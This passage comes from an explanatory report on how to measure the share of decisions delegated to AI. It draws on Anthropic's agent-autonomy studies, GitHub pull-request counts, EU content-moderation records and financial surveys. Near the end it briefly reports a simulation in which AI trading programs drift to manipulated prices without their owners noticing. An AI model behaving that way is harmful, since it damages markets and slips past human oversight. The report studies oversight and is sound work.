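Nolla Health's Utah pilot sets its stages by the number of patients. The company sends the state monthly reports that include how many patients it has served, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The number of patients isn't enough to calculate a share of prescriptions, because one patient may receive an initial prescription and several refills. A count of prescriptions would also be incomplete, because refusing one is a decision too. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, Fierce Healthcare reports. A count of renewals would leave out most of the other 28 percent, which may be the cases patients cared about most.

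One decision can also be counted as many. To grant a mortgage, a bank checks the applicant's identity, values the house, estimates income, sets an interest rate and says yes or no. If AI does everything except the last step, the bank could report that it has delegated 80 percent of its mortgage decisions or none of them. AI agents make this problem worse. An agent that books a business trip may run forty searches and clicks for what the traveller would have considered two decisions, the flight and the hotel. If a firm counted every action, its delegation share would rise whenever its agents became less efficient.

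A workable unit is an outcome that somebody could contest, such as a refused loan or a stopped benefit. This keeps the count close to what matters for human influence, and institutions with an appeals process already need records of such outcomes. The steps leading to an outcome then affect the decision's grade but don't count as separate decisions. This unit misses some decisions. If a tax office lets AI choose which returns to inspect, for example, the taxpayers it passes over get no letter and have no reason to appeal. In that case, each return the system considers would have to count as a decision.

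### Decisions that no person used to make

Two definitions of automation from the study of how people work with machines differ on whether new tasks count. *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, restricts the term to functions "formerly carried out by a human". Parasuraman and colleagues, quoted in the study notes *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, also include functions that a person could conceivably carry out.

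The difference is large for the bank. Before electronic approval, shops telephoned for permission to accept large card purchases but could accept small ones without asking. Many of the bank's million $50 approvals may therefore not replace a human decision. If all million are excluded, AI settles 400 of the remaining 2,005 decisions, and its share by count falls from 99.8 percent to 20.0 percent.

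New tasks can also make delegation appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year and has delegated 3,000 of them, or 30 percent. It then buys an AI system that rechecks all 10,000 claimants for fraud every month, which the clerks never had time to do. That adds 120,000 automated decisions a year and raises the share to 123,000 out of 130,000, or 94.6 percent, although the clerks still decide as many claims as before. The share should exclude the fraud checks because no person would otherwise have made them. The checks should still be counted separately, because the biggest change at the agency is that each claimant now has twelve more occasions a year on which a machine might stop their money.

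Price statisticians face a similar difficulty because shops keep selling new things. They price a fixed basket of goods and update it at set intervals. A delegation statistic could likewise start from a list of the decisions people made in some base year and then track who makes them. A fixed list also keeps abolished decisions from inflating the share. If the agency abolishes its hardship grants, which clerks awarded case by case, an ordinary delegation share rises because the total includes fewer human decisions. On a fixed list, the grants would be marked as discontinued. The drawback is that after ten years many of the listed decisions will no longer exist, and it will be hard to say what a person would otherwise have decided in an agency that nobody remembers running without AI.

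### Thermostats, autopilots and older software

The share of decisions delegated to AI depends on whether older automation counts as AI. Thermostats control when the boiler comes on, and autopilots have held aircraft on course for about a century. If devices like these count, people had delegated a great deal before anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, and the share has perhaps not changed much since. If they don't count, the share can jump even when people hand over no more decisions. Suppose a bank has approved card payments by fixed rules since the 1980s, then replaces the rules with a model trained on past payments. Its share by count rises from almost nothing to 99.8 percent, although its staff have as much work as before.

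Statistical offices have already had to define AI for their surveys, and *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys*, an OECD paper, compares their definitions. But when a model replaces fixed rules, the share of decisions delegated to AI would jump under any definition that counts the model as AI but not the rules. A better safeguard is to record whether a person, fixed rules or nobody settled each kind of decision before AI did. The statistic can then show separately how much AI has taken over from people.

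Replacing fixed rules with AI may still transfer some human judgement. If a rule refuses every loan whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of the applicant's income, a manager chose that limit and can defend or change it. A trained model that replaces the rule may have no cut-off that anyone chose. The acne system falls in between, since it can choose only from a list of treatments approved in advance. It would be reasonable to give the change from rule to model a degree above 0 and below 1, though any particular number would be arbitrary.

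### When one AI delegates to another

Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user.

A count that relies on logs can be wrong when one AI agent acts as another's user. Suppose a grocery wholesaler's buyer tells an AI purchasing agent to restock the warehouse. The purchasing agent has a second agent negotiate with suppliers, then approves the resulting deal. The second agent's log records that its user approved the deal. A statistician might put this at level 5, approval before action, even though no person saw the deal. To grade it properly, the statistician has to trace the instructions back to the nearest person and ask what that person could have stopped. The deal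 should also count once, however many agents worked on it, because otherwise the firm could raise its share by splitting one agent into ten.

Decisions are harder to classify when the buyer approved only a general plan. Suppose she agreed to spend up to $200,000 on coffee over three months, and the agents then made 300 purchases within that budget. Counting all 300 as approved would overstate her part, because she never chose between suppliers, but ignoring her approval would understate it. Under the rule about contestable outcomes, the budget counts as her decision and the 300 choices of supplier count as delegated.

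## What records of AI agents show about delegated work

AI developers and code-hosting sites log what AI agents do, and those logs are the closest thing to a running count of delegated work. Anthropic has published an unusual amount of detail about the use of Claude and Claude Code. Its figures cover software well but include little about work like that of the wholesaler, the benefits agency or the court.

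### Human involvement in a million tool calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude. Tool calls are the instructions an agent gives to do things like run code, look up a record or send a message. Claude assessed each call in the sample. A person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of them, and about 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. In 0.8 percent, the action seemed irreversible; the paper's example is sending an email to a customer.

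That leaves 27 percent of actions that AI apparently took alone. The true figure could be higher, because Claude sometimes mistakenly labeled an action as involving a person (for instance, when an agent was moderating a user's message). It was nearly always right when it labeled an action as involving nobody. But the figure could also overstate how much work is unsupervised, since a customer's staff may check an agent's output later, outside the API.

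People seemed to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Whatever the reason, people seemed to be less involved in the tasks where mistakes would be harder to spot.

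These are shares of steps, not of decisions that somebody could contest. Suppose a benefits agency's system looks up 999 records and then refuses one claim. Only 0.1 percent of its actions are hard to reverse, but the refusal is the one that matters to the claimant. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to work with many small steps, which is one reason software engineering makes up nearly half the sample. No other field accounts for more than a few percent. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. They don't know whether the cryptocurrency trades in the sample took place, and they believe many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

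### From approving actions to interrupting them

Claude Code's records are more complete, because Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. When the researchers collected their data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the tool asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time, and this rose to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions.

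Experienced users also interrupted more. A turn is the work Claude Code does between a user's instruction and the point where it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves each step has little reason to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, in which case experience would not explain all of the difference. Even they leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted, and they may or may not be watching closely during those turns.

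Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. This keeps the user involved in the decision, but the agent chooses which questions to ask and which options to offer.

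The auto-approval figures come from an older version of the product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026, unless the user had set a different default. In auto mode, an automatic classifier checks the agent's tool calls. If Anthropic repeated the February study, it would probably find many more sessions without manual approval, including sessions by people who had never thought about the setting. Companies on the Enterprise plan still had to turn auto mode on themselves, so their trend might be quite different.

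### The gap between possible and granted autonomy

Anthropic's researchers conclude that users grant Claude less autonomy than it could handle, and call the difference a "deployment overhang". The benefits agency example has the same gap between capability and delegation, because AI could settle half the cases but the agency had handed over only a tenth.

Their main evidence is the length of the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, but if capability had been the only limit, turn length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new model. The researchers suggest that the rise reflects users' growing trust in the tool, more ambitious tasks, and improvements to the product. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4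 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this is not directly comparable with its own figure of 45 minutes for the longest turns, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. The longest turns are also very unusual. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as new users arrived.

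Anthropic's labour market research gives another estimate of the gap by comparing the tasks that language models could in theory help with to the tasks people were using Claude for. *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, in The Decoder, reports that models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but actual use covered 33 percent. The difference of 61 percentage points doesn't measure the overhang, because speeding up a task is much less than completing it alone, and people who use another company's model for a task don't appear in Claude's records.

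There was probably a gap last winter, but nobody has a good measure of it. Such a gap can narrow abruptly. The new default in Claude Code is a small example, because one company changed how much new sessions on three plans would do without asking, all in a single day.

### Autonomy is not the same as automation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tries to measure how much users delegate to it. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used a classifier to rate how much freedom Claude had to make decisions in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference, roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating the same tasks more fully, such as giving a single instruction for a blog post instead of discussing it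 over 13 rounds. The rest came from differences in what people made with each product.

The score measures discretion, or how many choices a task leaves open. Building a website scores high, while translation scores low because the original text largely determines the result. Yet an older measure in the same series treats "translate this" as a clear example of automation, because the user hands over the whole task. On that measure, 52 percent of use on the Claude site was augmentation, in which people work with Claude on a task, down from 57 percent a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

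A translator whose clients have all switched to Claude would therefore show up in the automation share but barely in the autonomy score. And if a shop owner spends an hour discussing with Claude whether to close a branch, then does what it recommends, the conversation would probably count as augmentation. For human influence, the second case may be the more important of the two, and neither measure picks it up. (The February study has an autonomy score too, but it runs from 1 to 10 and measures how independently of instructions an agent seems to act, so the two scores can't form one series.)

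People seem to stay more involved in valuable work. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those from the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. The delegated share of work might therefore be lower if tasks are weighted by value than if they are counted equally. However, the work given to agents is becoming more valuable. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated from freelance job postings that the value of the typical task rose by about 25 percent, an increase that a count of sessions would not show.

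For the June report, the company also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. Those who automated most were the most hopeful about how AI would affect their pay, job security and sense of meaning over the next year. They may be right about themselves, since early delegators can get ahead of colleagues even if everyone loses influence once everyone delegates. The sample is also unrepresentative, because around 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees. Still, the result suggests that complaints from heavy users would be a poor way to detect gradual disempowerment.

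### Agent hours and hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic has also studied its own staff, because a company so dependent on AI might show what other employers will experience later. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

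The six-to-one ratio is a rough measure of the volume of agent activity, and converting it into a delegation share of 86 percent (six hours out of seven) would be a mistake. The researchers compared the total running time of all interactive agents, including their subagents, with the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. If an employee starts one agent and it runs nine others beside it for an hour, the count rises by ten hours. A model that did the same job twice as fast would halve the agents' hours without returning any work to people. The ratio also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them.

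Software engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. In a comparison of 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not, the first group added much more code after they started. Engineers later deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. But the engineers chose when to start using agents, so something else, such as a new project, might explain part of the increase.

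Even non-technical employees would need half their working week, or twenty hours, to read everything their agents produce. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token (the unit of text that models process) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which comes to about 300,000 words a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, and much of it is probably intermediate work. But at this volume, people have to supervise agents through sampling, summaries or tests, some of which AI will also carry out.

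Human attention has become the limit on what the agents get done. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. This could be reassuring, because people still direct much of the work, but it also gives managers a reason to take people out of the process. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who comes to the subject from safety science, points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Employees have responded to the limit on their attention by building tools to monitor agents and writing plans for them to follow. The share of sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent.

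The study's hiring figures suggest that some effects of delegation come early. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of existing technical staff. In non-technical departments, the junior share hardly changed. But Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and if its technical departments did too, they would have about twice as many junior employees as before. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

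Openings for junior technical staff dropped sharply after December 2025, and agents' total hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026. Protections for entry-level jobs triggered by that crossover would have come about three months late. The managers had seen what the newest models could do and changed their plans before agents had worked most of those hours, which is the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The effects of a shortage of juniors on an organisation's skills may take years to appear.

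Anthropic sells these agents, encourages its staff to use them and hasn't published the underlying data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the motives behind the study and its framing, since Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports something similar from interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but less hiring. That sample would not have included companies that had tried Claude and given it up.

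### Agents' share of proposed code changes

Programmers usually change shared software by opening a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review and then accept or reject. GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's code, publishes an annual report on activity on its site. The latest, *Octoverse* (2026), shows that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests in September, up from 17 percent in March. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the number of these requests reached 110 million, about six times the March figure. GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so it treats the share as a minimum.

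Unlike Anthropic's tool-call data, GitHub's figure includes people's work in the denominator, so it is close to a true delegation share. The share is broad because it includes drafts that a person may later revise or reject. Agents' pull requests also tend to contain more to review, with 87 percent changing several files, compared with 79 percent of other pull requests. These figures don't measure how carefully reviewers read them.

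Judging by rounded figures, agents seem to have added a great deal of new work on top of what people already did, so the rise from 17 to 40 percent does not mean that agents took over work people were doing in March. Agents opened about 18 million pull requests that month, a sixth of September's 110 million. If that was 17 percent of the March total, people opened roughly 90 million without a detectable agent. In September, 110 million at just over 40 percent implies a total of up to 275 million, so as many as 165 million had no detectable agent, though some of those surely came from agents that GitHub missed. Many of the changes agents made are probably ones that nobody would otherwise have made. Counting only the kinds of change that people were making in some base year would give a lower share.

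Researchers outside GitHub have to look for traces that agents leave in public projects, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and they generally find less.

| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Pull requests on GitHub that began with a detectable agent's draft | 17% in March 2026, over 40% in September |
| Amplifying's *Agent Trends* | A sample of public pull requests with an agent's mark | 32.5% up to September 27, 2026 |
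| AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) | Pull requests with an agent as co-author in 1 million open-source projects | 2% in October 2025, 10% in May 2026 |
| *Agentic Much?* (2026) | Projects with any trace of a coding agent, out of 129,134 | 15.85% to 22.60% |

The counts differ largely because they cover different things. AI World chose critical open-source software, whose maintainers may well be more cautious than a start-up working on its own product. Amplifying's tracker covers public projects, whereas GitHub has internal data for its whole platform. In the week to October 25, the tracker listed about 2.1 million marked pull requests from six agents, or roughly 9 million a month. That is less than a tenth of GitHub's count for September, so most of the agents' work appears to happen where outsiders can't see it. Public counts also miss some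 work in public projects, because a programmer can remove the co-author line or paste in code from a chat window.

*Agentic Much?* instead measures adoption. It counts projects, so one in which an agent once fixed a typing error has the same weight as one that agents maintain by themselves. Surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI have the same weakness. A later version of the study, covering 128,018 projects, put the adoption rate at 22.20 to 28.66 percent on February 21, 2026. The share on GitHub more than doubled in six months, so two careful counts made a few months apart could differ widely and both be right.

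The tracker also gives some indication of who starts the work. From mid-May to late August, agents opened 10.7 percent fewer pull requests per day at weekends than on weekdays, presumably because their users were off work. By late October, the difference had fallen to 2.1 percent, according to Amplifying. More agents may now run on schedules or start without being asked, but an influx of hobbyists would also narrow the gap.

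Even when AI writes a very high share of the code, that share doesn't show how much authority people have given up. The State of AI reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, and distinguishes this from the claim that 80 percent of Anthropic's engineers have moved to agents. An engineer can have an agent write all the code and still make most of the important decisions, including what to build. If the engineer starts asking the agent what to build next, the agent gains influence over those decisions, but its share of the code stays the same.

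### Adding up records from different companies

Usage data from other developers is mostly about conversations. According to The Decoder, Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant and found that knowledge workers and customer service staff were especially exposed to AI, but warned against equating what AI can do with automation. The outside research that Anthropic cites includes a 2025 analysis of usage at the AI search company Perplexity, where the main purposes were productivity and learning. It also includes a 2025 survey of practitioners, which found that agents in everyday business use were mostly simple and supervised.

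No one can simply add different companies' records together. A programmer who uses both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code appears in two companies' records, and each company defines sessions, tasks and autonomy in its own way. Many of the labels also come from AI models, which may make the same mistake thousands of times. If a developer replaces the model that does the labelling, the measured autonomy of its users could change even if their behaviour does not. To check for this, the developer could have the old and new models label the same sample, and have people check some of it where privacy rules allow.

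A developer's records also contain only the work that reached its AI. If a benefits agency sends Anthropic's model 3,000 claims, Anthropic might be able to estimate how many the model settled alone, but it would not know whether the agency handled 4,000 claims that year or 400,000. GitHub avoids this problem because people and agents submit their changes through the same system. Most other institutions would have to supply the total amount of work.

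To measure delegation, records of AI agents would have to show what people did with the AI's output and how much work they did without AI. When a judge asks a chatbot to draft a ruling, the developer can log the request and the draft. Only the court knows whether the judge rewrote the draft before signing it, and how many other rulings that month involved no AI.

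## Automated decisions in finance, on platforms and in government

In a few fields, laws or regulators make institutions disclose some information that AI developers can't see. Most of the resulting figures count firms or AI systems, but people often quote them as if they measured how much those firms had delegated to AI. One large public source does count decisions, and it covers the moderation of posts and products on European websites.

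### Labelled decisions on European platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, hides a product or suspends an account must send the user a "statement of reasons" and a copy to the European Commission's public database. Very small firms are exempt, and platforms needn't file statements for bulk commercial spam.

If a marketplace takes down a shop's listing for a toy, the statement records the type of restriction, the countries it covers, whether the toy was illegal or only against the marketplace's terms, and whether somebody had reported it. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out two compulsory fields on automation. In the first, the marketplace states whether automated means detected the listing. In the second, it labels the decision as fully, partially or not automated. The database therefore separates detection from the decision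 that follows. Each entry is a good unit for a delegation share because it is an outcome that somebody could contest.

According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms filed 3.80 billion statements in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. They labelled 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. This is a strict measure of delegation because it excludes partially automated decisions.

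The 43 percent is mainly a share of decisions about shopping, though. Maynard points out in *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, and he advises choosing a platform before adding anything up. If Google changed how it labels those removals, the 43 percent could change a lot without any change in how Europeans' posts are moderated. Many of the removals are also decisions that no person would have made if software had not made them.

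The database covers only restrictions. If a woman reports a threatening message and an automated system decides to leave it up, the platform files no entry, although that decision may matter more to her than a restricted toy listing matters to a shop. The database also has no field for appeals, so it doesn't show how often users got a decision overturned. Platforms publish appeal figures only as totals, in separate reports.

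### How far to trust the labels

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, and found that the platforms had only partly followed its structure. The European Commission has since revised the database and prescribed a common format for the platforms' own reports. The first reports in that format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

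The new format made a better test possible, because the two sources should describe the same decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared them for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from the same eight platforms. Here are the numbers of restrictions that seven of them imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

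| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook's two figures are reasonably close, but YouTube's differ by a factor of more than 150. Snapchat's figures for restrictions that followed a notice of illegal content differ in the opposite direction, with about 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report.

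The automation labels are also unreliable. TikTok labelled 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated, which roughly fits its report. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Pinterest labelled 99 percent of its decisions as partially automated, but its report describes very high levels of full automation.

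Pinterest filed about 169 million of the 630 million statements. If it relabeled its decisions from "partially" to "fully" automated, the fully automated share across the eight platforms would rise by about 27 percentage points, even if Pinterest still made those decisions in the same way.

Some of this may be carelessness. X did badly in the database but well in its own report, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two. But they also think platforms interpret "partially automated" differently, and ask the European Commission for stricter definitions. The term could describe a moderator who approves each removal, or a system that settles the easy cases and passes the rest to a moderator. The Commission runs consistency checks, according to its *General FAQ*. These checks can find a missing date, but somebody would have to inspect a sample of cases inside the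 company to find out whether a moderator looked at a particular item.

The database does have the advantage of being much faster than annual surveys. X was the slowest of the eight platforms, with a median delay of 31 days between decision and filing, and TikTok's was 18 days. Trends on a single platform may also be informative if its labelling habits stay the same, even where its reported level of automation is doubtful.

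### What British financial firms let AI do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, survey firms about AI about every two years. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, including the part about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 percent of those 105 had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, meaning they start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

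The previous edition, two years earlier, also contained a figure of 2 percent, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the earlier one is a share of AI uses and the newer one is a share of firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 55 percent of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2 percent made decisions fully autonomously. The newer figure represents about two of 105 firms, which might have one autonomous agent each or several hundred.

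The 2 percent also understates how much the agents do alone. Forty-six percent of the firms had agents that can act within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that need approval only for certain actions. For example, a bank's agent might be allowed to refund any disputed charge under £50 without asking anyone. The survey would put that agent under predefined rules, but a strict delegation share would count every refund as fully delegated. So the share of firms that have delegated some decisions completely is probably closer to half than to 2 percent.

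Firms were much more cautious about sensitive decisions. No more than 9 percent used agents, or expected to within a year, for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. However, all the survey figures came from the firms surveyed, and a regulated firm has an obvious reason to tell its regulator that people are in charge.

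A survey of agents can also miss older systems. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which accounted for 32 percent of all uses. It is a statistical method that predates chatbots, and lenders often use it to score applicants. A bank that has used such a model for years to accept or refuse card payments could truthfully answer that it has no autonomous agents.

The regulators would have to ask how many decisions each system made, and how many decisions people made without it, to turn either edition into a delegation share. They already ask how important each system is. In 2024, firms rated 16 percent of their uses as highly material, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Outside suppliers now provide 53 percent of the highly material systems, up from 35 percent two years earlier. A bank can therefore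 delegate a decision to a model and also depend on another company to keep the model running. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of the firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth.

### Algorithmic trading and the people who own the money

Computers have made many trading decisions for decades, although four of the largest financial firms may not let AI decide trades. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. High-frequency trading is a very fast form of this, in which firms place and cancel orders within fractions of a second.

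The best-documented European figures on automated trading are old and cover only high-frequency trading. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, studied 100 shares in nine countries in May 2013. It found that high-frequency trading made up 24 percent of the value traded when counting only firms whose main business it is, and 43 percent when counting anyone who changes or cancels orders fast enough, including investment banks, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* gives other ESMA estimates of about 60 percent of orders but 22 percent of value. In the United States, high-frequency trading accounted for just over half of share volume around the same time, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*.

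Better figures should be possible. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to report, for each transaction, which person or algorithm inside the firm made the investment decision and which one executed it. A regulator could use those two fields to calculate the share of investment decisions and the share of executions delegated to algorithms, by number or value of transactions. ESMA has recently focused on controls. In February, ESMA (2026) issued guidance to national regulators because they had been supervising algorithmic trading in different ways. The guidance covers governance, testing, outsourcing and pre-trade controls. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes pre-trade controls as a way to keep erroneous orders from reaching the market.

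Share trading is heavily automated, yet it is hard to argue that it is one of the places where people have lost the most influence, which suggests that deployment is not itself the hazard. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund decide to put €50 million into a railway company, and their broker's algorithm splits the purchase into 4,000 small orders over three days. The algorithm makes almost all of the decisions by number, but the trustees chose the railway, and they can sell the shares or vote against its directors. Floor traders lost their jobs and whatever influence came with them, but the owners of the money kept most of their influence because the decisions the algorithm took over matter very little except in total.

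People can also stop automated systems, and have done so. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered. The fall in the main futures contract ended after the exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Stopping one firm's system can be harder. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders for about 45 minutes before staff could shut it down. The firm lost more than $460 million and soon lost its independence. Its owners bore the loss, and savers elsewhere hardly noticed.

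So humans can keep control despite a high delegation share when people outside the system set its goals, can measure its failures in money by the end of the day, and can switch it off without depriving anyone of something they need. A benefits agency meets few of these conditions. Its errors may take months to surface, and some claimants can't buy food if it stops paying for a day.

Even in trading, the switch protects people only from failures they can see. In a Wharton School simulation described by 凤凰网, AI trading programs gradually arrived at manipulated prices without communicating, by responding to one another's moves. The owner of such a program would see good profits and have no reason to intervene, and an exchange would see no crash. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a related worry that AI agents at different institutions could respond to similar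 information and amplify a market movement, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Nobody might control the combined effect of these agents, even if every owner has full control of their own.

The argument would also look stronger if funds delegated to AI the choice of the railway, and then the votes on its directors. The number of automated decisions would rise by only a few thousand among many millions, but people would lose most of the influence that comes with owning shares.

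### Purchases by AI agents

People can also delegate shopping to AI agents, but agents' purchases are difficult to count. An agent can order through the customer's account with the customer's card, so the shop may be unable to tell which of them placed the order. The number of visitors that chatbots send to shops doesn't measure delegation, because most of those visitors still decide for themselves what to buy. Estimates of sales that AI "influenced" are worse, since they may include any customer who saw an automatic recommendation. Card companies are better placed to count agents' purchases. Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in 2025 that give agents their own payment credentials, which would let the companies count these purchases alongside all others. The counts would miss purchases that agents made with their owners' card numbers.

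Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* gives some idea of what a fully delegated market might be like. For a week, employees in the company's San Francisco office traded personal belongings through a marketplace in which AI agents made every deal. Claude first interviewed people about what they might want to sell. The agents then found one another's offers, haggled, and completed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

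The company also found that stronger models got better deals, and that the people with weaker agents generally didn't notice they had done worse. Everyone in this market had delegated 100 percent of the bargaining, so a delegation share couldn't have distinguished the winners from the losers. The stakes were low and the traders were colleagues at an AI company, so it is risky to generalize about prices. But the same gap could plausibly arise between a tenant's free agent and the one a large landlord pays for.

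### Lists of government systems

Governments publish a fair amount about their AI systems but much less about how many decisions those systems make. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. The combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries when first published. Since 2025, agencies have also had to mark uses as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

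That category picks out the uses that matter most to the public, but it can include both a system that refuses claims by itself and one whose recommendations an official reads and signs. Each system also counts as one entry, no matter how often the agency uses it. Suppose one benefits agency has a single AI system that decides 3 million claims a year, and another has forty systems that summarize documents and answer staff questions. The second agency would have forty times as many entries, even though it had delegated almost nothing.

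Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes somewhat closer to a count of automated decisions. Departments that follow it explain how a tool fits into a decision, what people review, how someone affected can appeal and how often they use the tool. The answers about frequency could supply the count, but departments write them in their own words, so they are hard to add up. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records by January 2025, nearly a year after the government made the standard mandatory for its main departments.

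Official counts of automated decisions needn't be difficult. Swedish agencies make many decisions with no official involved. In 2020 Sweden's national audit office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, personal income tax and learner driver permits, and concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient but that they didn't check the results well enough. Each of these decisions leaves a case file that shows whether an official handled it, so an agency could publish the share made without one every month. However, most of the decisions follow fixed rules written by people, so this share would measure automation in general more than AI.

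### Robodebt

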